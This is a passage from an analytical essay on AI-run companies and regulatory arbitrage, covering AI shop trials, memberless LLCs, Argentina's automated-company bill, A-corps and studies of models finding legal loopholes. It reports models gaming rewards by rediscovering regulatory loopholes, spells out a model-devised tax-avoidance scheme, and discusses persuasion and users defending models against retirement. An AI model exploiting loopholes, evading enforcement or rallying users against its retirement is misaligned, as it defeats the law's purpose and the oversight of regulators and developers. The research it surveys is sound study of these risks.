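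British financial firms applied to the sandbox because running a regulated financial business there without authorization is a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, and investors and banks avoid firms that try it. Doctronic was in a similar position, since practising medicine without a licence is also a crime. A sandbox is much less attractive where the penalty is a fine that investors will cover.

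Governments can change that calculation by stopping unlicensed launches quickly, or by refusing permits to firms that launch without permission. San Francisco did both with scooter firms, though it let most of them back in a year later. These measures work better if neighbouring governments adopt them too. When California stopped Uber's self-driving cars, Uber moved them to Arizona.

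## Companies run by AI: what exists and who answers for them

Uber, Binance and the other firms described so far had executives whom a prosecutor could charge and owners who could lose money. In an AI-run organization, AI systems make most of the operating decisions, whoever owns it. By late 2026 a few small ones existed, all owned or controlled by people, though some American company law may already allow one that no person owns or controls.

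### What AI already runs

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people restocked the shelves. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. In about a month the shop's funds fell from $1,000 to less than $800.

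Newer models did better in a second trial, which Anthropic reported that December, and the shop mostly made money. But staff nearly persuaded the agents to agree a price for onions months before delivery, a kind of contract that American law has banned since 1958. The shop's agent also offered to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. These mistakes came from failing to check the law, not from looking for gaps in it, and a member of staff had to point out the problem with the onions.

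Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, bought real businesses. In July 2026 it announced that it would spend up to $1 million on a small online business and try to double its revenue in six months. On 9 November it launched Steve-001, a network of AI agents that now runs three small digital businesses, as Stanciuc reported in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (2026). Monthly revenue at one has grown by 127.7%. Another still earns about 3% less than when Skyfall bought it, and the third had been using Steve-001 for only a week.

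These are Skyfall AI's own figures. It measured the growth over a quarter but had run the business on Steve for only "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over. Skyfall also keeps the businesses anonymous, so the growth could be from a small base. Going from $1,000 a month to $2,277 is also an increase of 127.7%. The second result may be more impressive than it looks, because that business had been losing revenue for five years and has now stabilized.

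Steve checks each proposed action against the owner's rules. Depending on the rule, it goes ahead, goes ahead and notifies the owner, waits for approval, or stops. For example, an owner could let it refund up to $30 without asking. Steve can also rewrite parts of its own software. After two agents kept passing the same website update back and forth, it changed its instructions so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. Skyfall calls Steve the world's first AI chief executive, but the human owner sets the goals and makes the most important decisions, which is much of a chief executive's job.

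NanoCorp sells AI agents that can create a product, put up a website, set up payment links, handle e-mail and look for customers. Journal du Net's *NanoCorp* (2026) describes a test of the software using an invented business that would check whether AI agents could find and understand a company's website. The software researched competitors, asked questions about the idea, and suggested prices and ways to find customers. NanoCorp claims that people used it to create more than 6,000 autonomous companies in a month, but many of them may have no customers.

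| | What the software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's shop | Chose stock, set prices, answered customers | Provided the money, restocked the shelves |
| Skyfall's businesses | Tested customer e-mails, updated a website, planned work | Bought the businesses, set goals and limits, approved major decisions |
| NanoCorp's test business | Researched competitors, suggested prices and a sales plan | Wrote the pitch, answered questions about it |

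A person also has to open the company's accounts, because banks and payment companies generally have to identify the people behind a business before they will move its money.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That is very fast progress, but a business depends on many such jobs. If each succeeded independently at the 41.3% rate, the chance of completing five in a row would be about 1%. A business can check its work and try again, so this estimate understates what the agents could do, but the difficulty of completing several jobs in a row helps explain why Skyfall started with small companies and kept a person in charge.

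### A company with no members

Software can't normally own property or sign a contract for itself. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, thinks a limited liability company (LLC) can get round this. An LLC is a legal person that can own property, make contracts and go to court. Its owners, called members, usually aren't liable for its debts, and they set most of its rules in a private contract called the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

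1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder gives it an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software, and any equipment it needs, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, so the LLC has no members.

The LLC still exists and its operating agreement still binds it, so the software can in effect buy a house or hire a lawyer through the company. The state can regulate, sue or dissolve the company like any other, but nobody inside it can overrule the software.

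Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, objects to the last step. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", and Scherer argues that a company with none is no longer an LLC. He also expects courts to reject the whole scheme as absurd.

Bayern answers that a statute's definitions don't override its operative provisions. Virginia lets people create an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for adding a member. Under a model law that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but the operating agreement can change that period. Dissolution only starts the process of closing the company, which can take years.

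Bayern's reading of the text is probably the better one. But he admits that legislators wrote some of these provisions for "shelf" companies, which a lawyer registers in advance and keeps until a client needs one. A judge could reasonably decide that a rule for companies waiting for an owner doesn't cover one that will never have an owner.

He has a second method in case the first fails in court. The founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each LLC still has one member, though no human belongs to either. A founder could also lie about who the members are, because operating agreements are private and outsiders rarely see them.

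Delay also helps the company. In Bayern's example, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the house is worth $390,000 by the time the neighbours find out and sue. A court that dissolved the company would have to decide who gets the house. An online service might have completed millions of transactions by then. Such purchases and transactions are hard to undo, and a memberless company could accumulate them without anybody noticing that it was unusual.

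### Choosing a friendlier place to register

Bayern's method needs only one state to accept it. American courts usually decide questions about a company's internal management under the law of the state where it registered, even if it does all its business elsewhere.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki accepts Bayern's legal argument but finds the result alarming. States earn money from registering companies, so legislators are reluctant to add requirements that might drive customers away. If one state banned companies under software control, founders could register in another, and existing companies could move. LoPucki concludes that this competition makes it "virtually impossible" for any government to regulate software-controlled companies.

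He also shows how little registries check who runs a company. Delaware law says directors must be human, yet when LoPucki filed an annual report for a Delaware corporation with no directors, the state accepted his payment and listed the company as in good standing. He cites a study in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to firms that set them up for clients, and almost half the firms didn't ask for proper identification. One of the researchers opened an account at a large American bank for an anonymous Nevada corporation, using a scan of a driving licence with an old address. The licence belonged to a real person, but software with a willing human helper could easily get one.

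LoPucki's prediction about reform was partly right. In 2018 he thought a bill requiring companies to name their real owners had little chance of passing. Congress passed such a law in January 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies created in the United States, which removed most of the law's effect on the companies he was worried about.

His conclusion is too strong, though, because a government can regulate what a company does without controlling where it registered. San Francisco took Bird's scooters off the pavement and New York made Airbnb check each host's registration, both without changing company law. A memberless company from a permissive state would need the same permits as any other company. LoPucki's point matters most for online businesses that a city can't easily find, and for what happens after one causes harm.

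### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 companies law. The bill would create the "automated company", which could operate through algorithms or AI without employees. It would also recognize decentralized autonomous organizations, whose members hold tokens on a blockchain and whose rules run partly or wholly as software. To attract AI businesses, President Javier Milei also offered low taxes and little regulation.

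The bill required more human involvement than its publicity suggested. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), even the most autonomous type of company would need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature. A human promoter would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation, and the company would need a compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules applied. But signing documents and covering the first debts do not by themselves make a person responsible for what the software does later.

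Milei defended the plan in the Financial Times, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked it days later. Harari argued that taking accountable people out of a company's decisions creates the kind of liability gap that company law is supposed to prevent. Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company. Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619, built Batavia there, and ruled the region from it as a private empire. People ran the Dutch East India Company, so the example is a better warning about powerful companies than about software.

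Milei answered that a defined legal category would make AI businesses easier to regulate, because officials would have a named company to pursue. He has a point, as long as officials can trace the company to someone who can answer for it or to money that a court can take.

Opposition continued in the Senate. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told senators in June that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe, as Ybarra reported in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (2026). At a hearing on 11 August, most of the speakers invited by the Peronist opposition criticized the bill, according to La Prensa's *Senado* (2026). One was Ricardo Nissen, a former head of the companies inspectorate, who had resisted an earlier, simplified type of company because he thought it helped money launderers and tax evaders.

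The government backed down on 19 August, when Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported that the final wording was still under discussion and that the full Senate would not vote before the second week of September. The bill was still in committee, with more speakers due the following week.

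Bullrich spoke of "physical" responsible persons, but she also said the company's management should include at least one suitable legal person, which could be another company. If the wording allows that, a founder could give the job to a shell company with no money, and the concession would achieve very little.

### A-corps

Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib think Milei's basic idea is right but that his bill leaves out the most important part, which is how the law would first work out which AI caused the harm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks Claude to speed up a home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which use other companies' agents, some of which disappear when the job is done. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network, and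 nobody can tell which agent approved the connection.

The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record. Every official act would need a digital certificate belonging to that A-corp. The AI system in charge could give other agents limited permissions, such as authority to spend a small sum.

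The certificate connects each act to a human owner and is also meant to influence the AI systems directly. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and an A-corp would hold both. If a court could take them away after a violation, the agent in charge would have a reason to obey the law and supervise its subordinates. A badly managed A-corp would run out of money and disappear.

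That last argument has a weakness, because a badly managed A-corp may hurt many people before it fails. It also holds only if agents respond sensibly to the risk of losing money, but the first agent in Anthropic's shop sold goods below cost. The case for registering owners is stronger because it doesn't depend on the software's behaviour.

Argentina's bill would require an automated company to disclose its automation in its charter and put the word "Automatizada" in its name. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, calls this "a label, not a leash". The post supports another part of the bill, which would make the company pay for harm its agents cause. But without a register of owners or a way to connect an agent to a company, a victim may not know whom to sue.

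### When a fine can't be collected

A victim who finds the responsible company may still get nothing if it is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets within a court's reach for a fine or damages award to matter.

Suppose an automated lending service makes $20,000 a month in profit, sends it abroad, and keeps $5,000 in its account. It cheats its customers and has a 50% chance of being caught and ordered to pay $1 million. A company with enough money to pay would expect to lose $500,000. Because the court could collect only the $5,000 in the account, this service would expect to lose $2,500, less than four days' profit. Raising the fine to $10 million would not increase that expected loss.

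People already do this with shell companies, but prosecutors can charge the managers, as they did at Binance, and a judge can sometimes make owners pay if they emptied the company to avoid its debts. An AI system can't go to prison, and a memberless company has no owner to pursue. The founder may still be liable for setting it up, if anyone can identify them.

A memberless company may have more for a court to seize than a shell whose owner empties it every month, because it has no owners to receive the profits and must keep or spend them. But the software could move the money to another company it controls, or hold it as cryptocurrency.

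Registering as an A-corp would not by itself solve the problem, because a registered company with $5,000 can also lose only $5,000. Governments can require money in advance, as California did with insurance for ride-hailing companies and Congress did with reserves for stablecoin issuers. An insurer that would have to pay for the harm has a reason to check the software before it covers the business. A government could also revoke an A-corp's certificate, which would hurt even a company with no money if its banks and suppliers then refused to deal with it.

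Skyfall's businesses don't raise this problem yet. Their owner has an office in San Francisco, named founders, and investors that include Fidelity, so an injured customer would know whom to sue.

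## Searching for legal gaps and launching in many places at once

An AI-run organization could follow the strategy of Uber or Binance in six steps: find a gap in the law, design a product for it, set up locally, launch, watch for enforcement, and adapt. AI makes some of these steps much cheaper, so one organization might try many gaps in many places at once. Nobody has yet documented an AI-run organization carrying out the whole strategy, though researchers have seen models find loopholes in tests, and companies have let models run small shops and websites.

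| Step | What AI can speed up | What still takes time | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a gap | Reading statutes, proposing strategies | Checking that a strategy is legally sound | Observed in tests |
| Design a product | Writing software and contract terms | Finding something people want | Observed for simple online products |
| Set up locally | Filling in forms, translating documents | Getting licences and bank accounts | Mostly projected |
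| Launch | Publishing websites and advertisements | Winning users, delivering equipment | Observed for small online businesses |
| Watch for enforcement | Reading court filings and official notices | Learning what officials plan in private | Projected |
| Adapt | Rewriting the product to fit a new rule | Getting a court to accept the new version | Observed in simulations |

### Finding a gap

In 2021 the security researcher Bruce Schneier argued in *The Coming AI Hackers* that AI could find thousands of loopholes in tax codes and banking regulations, because these are large sets of interacting rules, much like computer code. Someone might ask an AI to find a loophole, or an AI might find one by accident while pursuing an ordinary goal. Schneier thought accidental discoveries were more dangerous because people might never learn of them.

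The most direct test has come from tax law. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, collected 36 American tax-avoidance strategies, most from the tax authority's public list of abusive schemes. They gave two models the relevant legal texts, a taxpayer's circumstances and a goal, and asked for a complete plan. An expert in tax law judged that OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully working strategy in 11 of the 36 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in seven.

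One of o1-preview's strategies seems to be new. The taxpayer takes the largest share of a pooled investment fund. The fund buys a pair of contracts, one of which will gain whatever the other loses. It sells the losing contract first, so most of the loss goes to the taxpayer. Other investors then add money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share, and the fund sells the winning contract. The taxpayer can report most of the loss and little of the gain. Because both sales happen in the same tax year, the strategy avoids the restrictions that Congress placed on such pairs.

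The test made the search easier than it would be in practice. The models received only the relevant parts of the right laws, and a goal that somebody had reached before. But both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

The models were worse at recognizing a bad strategy. Blair-Stanek and colleagues made each of the 36 strategies unworkable by changing one step, then asked three newer models whether the result was at least legally viable. OpenAI's o3 approved 12 of the broken strategies, Google's Gemini 2.5 approved 14 and Anthropic's Claude 4 approved 20. These results give a rough estimate of how well AI could screen its own ideas. If o1-preview writes 36 strategies, 11 will work and 25 won't. A checker like o3 would approve nearly all of the 11 and about eight of the 25, so a little over half of the approved strategies would work. This is probably optimistic, because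 the models' grades for newly written strategies agreed poorly with the expert's.

A regulatory entrepreneur might not mind. "Viable" here means the strategy has a reasonable basis in the law, which may be enough to avoid a tax penalty even if the taxpayer would lose in court. Barry and Pollman described a similar standard for startups, which need a plausible legal argument more than a correct one.

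Finding an unknown flaw in a whole statute is harder. For *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025), lawyers planted serious flaws in real legislation and six models looked for them. The best model found 10%, with a margin of error that included zero. Real flaws of this kind can go unnoticed for a long time. Australia's constitution has barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901, but people didn't realize until 2017 that foreign citizenship laws disqualified several sitting members. The deputy prime minister had to leave office, and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

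Models can also find loopholes unprompted. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built simulations of 32 real regulations and left out later amendments that had closed loopholes. They then trained a model to score as highly as possible under the old rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. It rediscovered 61% of the loopholes those amendments had closed. In one simulation, the model earned points for reaching a destination cheaply by air. It proposed buying a ticket to a more distant city, getting off at the stopover, and taking only hand luggage so that no bags would travel on.

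The model found 61% of the loopholes after training, but it found 54% without training when allowed to write as many plans, so the training added only about seven percentage points. The loopholes were also public knowledge, so the model may have read about some of them. More worryingly, multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed the model's first success but hardly reduced the number of loopholes it eventually found. However, those penalties only took points off a score, while a real regulator can also close the business.

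### Errors in legal research

An organization that launches in many places needs accurate legal research in each of them. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 413 questions about American law and tools to search the web and court cases. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, got 42.9% fully correct. If that rate applied to state-by-state research, a company entering ten states would get about four fully correct analyses, without knowing which. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the current figure is probably higher. But models that took more steps or cost more to run weren't reliably more accurate, so a company can't count on getting better research by spending more.

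Some errors would ruin even a plausible argument. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test in which commercial legal research tools gave invented or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries. It also cites a tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI-generated falsehoods, 1,264 of them from 2026. Some of the increase in 2026 must come from more lawyers using AI and more judges checking for mistakes.

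Results also vary by country and by type of rule. The best models earned about 75% of the available marks on Chinese legal tasks in *LexRubric* (2026). For Thai law, *NitiBench+* (2026) compared the statute sections that models cited with those a court had used. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the large companies' models scored between 0.46 and 0.66, even with a search tool. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), leading models handle simple eligibility rules well but fail when one exception depends on another, although newer models fail less often. This weakness matters for finding loopholes, because many of them are exceptions to exceptions.

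### An AI that obeys the law

Developers could try to prevent abuse by building AI that obeys the law. *Law-Following AI*, a proposal from the Institute for Law & AI, would give AI agents a broad set of legal duties and require developers to design them to obey those duties rigorously. Binance hid customers from regulators, and such an agent should refuse to help a company do that.

An AI system that obeys the law could still use a loophole. Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote the proposal, concedes in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026) that clever AI systems will be good at finding gaps in the law and that obedience can't stop them from exploiting these, because loopholes "remain legal by definition". Training might make the problem worse. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that developers who chase high scores on tests of legal compliance could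 end up with systems that break the law in ways that are hard to detect.

O'Keefe's point is right about real loopholes, but people often don't know whether a loophole is real until a court decides. Aereo designed its thousands of tiny antennas around a supposed gap in copyright law, and the Supreme Court held that the gap did not exist. It therefore matters a lot how a law-following agent acts when it is unsure. An agent that needs only a plausible legal argument would have launched Uber, while one that must be confident of winning in court might have refused, and would also turn down some useful businesses that are probably legal.

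An agent could instead try to respect a law's purpose. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) discusses agents that treat legal rules as standards for their own conduct rather than as threats of punishment. He thinks such agents might follow the spirit of a law as well as its wording, but admits that building one would be very difficult. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, the trained model recognized only 37% of its own loopholes as exploitative when asked. People also disagree about the purpose of some laws. A taxi company might say that a limit on licences protects passengers, while Uber would say that it protects taxi companies.

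### Running the business after launch

A business that works in one place may fail in the next, even with the same software. Anthropic's AI-run shop mostly made money in the company's own offices in its second trial. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that when the same system ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A company that copied this system into 100 cities would also copy its weaknesses, and customers could share tricks for exploiting them.

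Software is better suited to watching for enforcement. It could read every new court filing and council agenda in 100 cities each morning, which few startups could pay people to do. But much of what matters happens in private, and Uber learned what officials were thinking by hiring lobbyists who knew them.

To test adaptation, Liu and colleagues also ran five of their simulations for 100 rounds, adding rules as they went to close the loopholes that the model had used, and the model continued to find more. In the simulations of drug patents and credit cards, its later plans obeyed the wording of the new rules but worked in much the same way as its earlier ones. A real legislature would respond far more slowly, so a company could use each version of a scheme for months. But a judge, unlike the simulation, can treat a reworded scheme as the same one.

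### When a cheap launch pays

Lower costs can make launches worthwhile even if most of them fail. In an invented example, each launch has a 10% chance of earning $4 million and a 90% chance of incurring a $100,000 penalty. That averages $400,000 in income and $90,000 in penalties per launch, or $310,000 before the cost of launching. The company would therefore lose an average of $190,000 per launch if launching cost $500,000, but gain $260,000 if it cost $50,000.

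The tenfold fall in cost is also invented, and cheaper legal research alone wouldn't produce it. Each strategy in the tax study took an expert at least nine hours to write out and verify. Blair-Stanek and colleagues say many such lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour, so the work on each strategy would cost about $9,000. Most of the saving would have to come from software, staff and marketing.

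A government could restore the deterrent by raising the penalty. If each launch costs $50,000, the expected gain disappears once the penalty passes about $389,000, since 90% of that is $350,000. This assumes the government always collects. If it can collect from only one failed launch in four, the penalty has to be about $1.56 million. No fine will deter a judgment-proof company, which has no assets to collect.

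### When one ruling decides every launch

A company that makes 100 of these launches at $50,000 each should expect to gain $26 million in total. Most of the launches will probably fail, but the company needs only four successes to make money. If the launches succeed or fail independently, its chance of getting fewer than four is about 0.8%.

Legal risks are rarely independent. If every launch relies on the same reading of a national law, one court ruling can decide them all. The expected gain is still $26 million, but the company has a 90% chance of losing $15 million and a 10% chance of gaining $395 million. Launching 100 times has not made the bet any safer, though a venture capital fund might still take it.

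A ruling could also end launches that were going well. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a court bans the whole practice before any launch has earned money, and that every banned launch incurs the penalty. The expected gain per launch then falls from $260,000 to $55,000. If the chance of a ban is above about 63%, the company should expect a loss. Launching widely probably brings a ruling sooner, because it gives more opponents a reason to sue. Kalshi's nationwide launch of sports contracts, for example, led to rulings from three federal appeals courts within two years.

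The launches may also fail together because they share software. Kolt points out that agents that look different are likely to use one of a few underlying models, so their behaviour could be highly correlated. If the model behind the launches misreads a common legal exception, it may make the same mistake in every state with that exception.

If one ruling will decide the outcome everywhere, the company would do better to launch in one place, wait for the result and launch in the other 99 only if it wins. With the same figures, that raises the expected gain from $26 million to about $39 million. Launching everywhere at once makes more sense when waiting would hurt the company, for example because rivals would copy the product or because later cities would learn from the first, as they seem to have done with Uber.

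### Banks, app stores and other gatekeepers

An AI-run organization also depends on other companies, which can refuse to serve it without waiting for a court. Banks and payment firms check who is behind a business because the law penalizes them if they don't. Apple and Google decide which apps their stores carry, which gave Apple more power over Uber than most city governments had. In early 2015 Apple's chief executive reportedly threatened to remove Uber's app because it was secretly tagging iPhones, and Uber stopped.

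These dependencies matter more for an organization with 100 launches than for 100 separate startups. If all its launches use the same payment account and the same app, a single refusal stops them all. But gatekeepers protect their own interests, so a bank might drop a legal business that attracts bad publicity and keep a legally doubtful one that pays high fees.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes deliberately using private companies in this way. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government, and businesses would face penalties if they bought access to a model without checking its registration. The government could then quickly stop the use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register that links each AI agent to an identified legal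 person, because courts answer questions about responsibility slowly and only after the event. This register would make it easier to see that one owner was behind 100 launches. Hadfield notes that the United States has no registration system specifically for AI.

A rule that a human must sign is a weaker barrier than it sounds. Kolt names two websites, HireHumans and Rent-A-Human, where AI agents can pay people for tasks in the physical world. One person might sign papers for 100 companies for a small fee.

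Licences and equipment would still slow expansion. Software can complete a licence application in minutes, but the regulator decides how long to take to review it. A scooter company has to buy scooters, ship them and find somewhere to repair them, so an AI-run organization could expand much faster in online lending or tax advice than in transport.

An AI-run organization would also have to find users, and AI doesn't give people more time to try new services. Even DraftKings and FanDuel had to advertise heavily, though many sports fans already wanted their product. AI can write the advertisements, but someone still has to pay to show them. If many AI-run organizations launch at once, they will compete for the same customers and probably drive up the price of advertising.

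### Regulators with the same tools

Governments can search for loopholes too, and some of the researchers intended their work to help with this. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their tax strategies to researchers at the Internal Revenue Service and published only five. Liu and colleagues suggest testing a rule with AI before it takes effect and having experts check each supposed loophole. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype meant to let public bodies evaluate every new tax law. The main obstacle is turning legal text into formal rules that a computer can explore, which language models did not do well enough.

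Finding legal gaps is harder for a government than for a company, because a company needs only one that works, while the government has to look for all of them. In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), a model flagged 312 ambiguities in 20 Greek laws, or nearly 16 per law. Many were phrases like "reasonable timeframe", which legislators may have left vague to give officials discretion, so someone would still have to read all 312 to find the few worth fixing.

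Closing a gap also takes longer than finding one. Schneier writes in *New Book*, a post announcing *A Hacker's Mind*, that our systems for dealing with loopholes "reflect the human pace of hack discovery" and could not cope with hundreds at a time. AI can help draft new laws, and Kolt mentions a Brazilian city that used it to write one in 2023. But drafting is a small part of the delay, and hearings and votes take as long as the people involved need. Gardhouse and colleagues add that governments struggle to pay for the expertise needed to supervise AI agents.

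Officials don't always need a new law, however. San Francisco used existing rules to begin impounding scooters that blocked the pavement, and California took only a week to revoke the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars. Neither used AI. A modest projection is that a regulator with AI could compare every new online service with its list of licence holders and, within days, order the unlicensed ones to stop.

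Kolt worries that if AI detects nearly every violation, people who think a law is wrong may face penalties before they can challenge it in court. The response lag would almost disappear. That would stop 100 careless launches, but it would also have stopped Uber in San Francisco before most residents had tried it.

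## Whether people would defend an AI-run organization

Faster enforcement could stop an AI-run organization before it has any users. One that survived its launch would still need a constituency, meaning people who will act politically for it because they use it, earn from it or are attached to it. Uber's riders signed its petitions, and hosts who earned money through Airbnb helped it defeat Proposition F in San Francisco. Some people now also feel attached to AI systems. An organization without real supporters can try to buy or fake support.

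### Customers and people who earn money

An AI-run organization could have human defenders even if it employed almost nobody, since Uber's drivers and Airbnb's hosts were mostly not employees either. Software could run a marketplace on which other people sell things, rent out rooms or find work. Barry and Pollman describe Airbnb advertisements in which hosts explained that the income helped them support elderly parents or pay for childcare. An AI-run rental site could find hosts with similar stories.

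An AI-run tax adviser would have a harder time finding people to defend it. Its customers might save a few hundred dollars a year, but none of them would earn a living from it, while accountants who lost work to it would have a strong reason to oppose it.

Software could also do much of the organizing. In 2015 Airbnb said it would help hosts and guests set up clubs in 100 American cities to campaign against rental restrictions. Barry and Pollman ask whether such support is really grassroots when a company starts it. But the hosts had their own money at stake, so their interest was real even with the company's help.

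TikTok ran the largest campaign of this kind. On 7 March 2024 it showed American users a message urging them to call Congress about a bill that would force its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose the American market. TikTok claimed 170 million users in the United States. Callers, many of them teenagers, overwhelmed some offices' phone lines. A House committee approved the bill that day by 50 to 0. The full House passed it six days later by 352 to 65, and President Biden signed it in April. Some members said the calls had strengthened the case for the bill by showing how easily a foreign-owned app could mobilize Americans.

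TikTok's popularity did not stop Congress from passing the law, but it probably made President Donald Trump reluctant to enforce it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but the app went offline for less than a day. Trump, who credited TikTok with helping him reach young voters, repeatedly postponed enforcement until a joint venture led by non-Chinese investors took over the American business in January 2026. An AI system that asked millions of people to call their representatives would probably meet the same suspicion in Congress that TikTok did, and the president might not be sympathetic.

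### People attached to an AI

The best evidence about people's attachment to AI comes from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many users liked for its warm style. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of that protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, while 13% described depending on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of about four each. The visible campaign was therefore small but very active, though OpenAI was also hearing from customers elsewhere.

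The second protest did not stop OpenAI from retiring GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT two weeks later, and it did so on schedule. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust", and PiunikaWeb (2026) reported plans for street protests at OpenAI's headquarters. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, about 11% of which concerned collective action.

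By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were choosing GPT-4o each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Only people with a paid plan could choose it, so that figure understates its appeal. Still, 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would be 800,000 people. If a quarter of them lived in the United States, an average congressional district would have about 460. They could fill a town hall meeting if they all turned up, but they would be too few to decide many elections.

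These users were also defending a model against the company that owned it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some responded to the retirement by building their own versions of the model. Lai describes earlier research on users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023. Some of them tried to "reincarnate" their companions on other services. People who can take a companion elsewhere have less reason to fight for the company that supplied it.

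In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the developer of Replika, another companion app, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. At about the same time, the company removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Lai cites a study in which users described the change as the death of their companion and felt betrayed. They complained mainly to the company, which restored the feature for existing users the next month. An AI-run organization might be better at directing such anger at a regulator, especially if the companion itself told users who was responsible.

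*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a warning that a model trained to respond well to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its retirement. If developers keep changing a model in ways that make users return to it, they may produce one that users will defend, even if the model has no plan to survive.

Users' attachment to Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, hasn't protected the company. Investors once valued it at more than $1 billion. It faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, and it announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Users couldn't clear the company's debts or get the lawsuits dismissed by being attached to it, and the youngest couldn't vote. But this only partly tests their political strength, because the company said the service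 would keep running, so most of them had no closure to protest.

### How well AI persuades

An AI-run organization could also try to talk people into supporting it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models. The leading models moved people's opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

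A firm benefits little from supporters who agree with it but don't act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, involving 14,779 British adults, that measured whether people would sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants talked for about seven minutes with either a model that tried to persuade them to sign or one that discussed something neutral. They counted as having signed only if they went to another website and entered their name and email address. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

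Changes in opinion and decisions to sign had different causes. Supplying facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An organization with satisfied but passive customers could therefore gain a lot, and much more than one that most people disliked.

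Participants were paid to talk to the model, so the results are hard to apply to ordinary life. If an organization with 100,000 customers persuaded 5% of them to spend seven minutes discussing a proposed ban, those 5,000 conversations would produce about 985 extra signatures at the higher of the two rates. A companion service could probably get far more people to talk, because its customers already use it for conversation.

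### Polls and data centres

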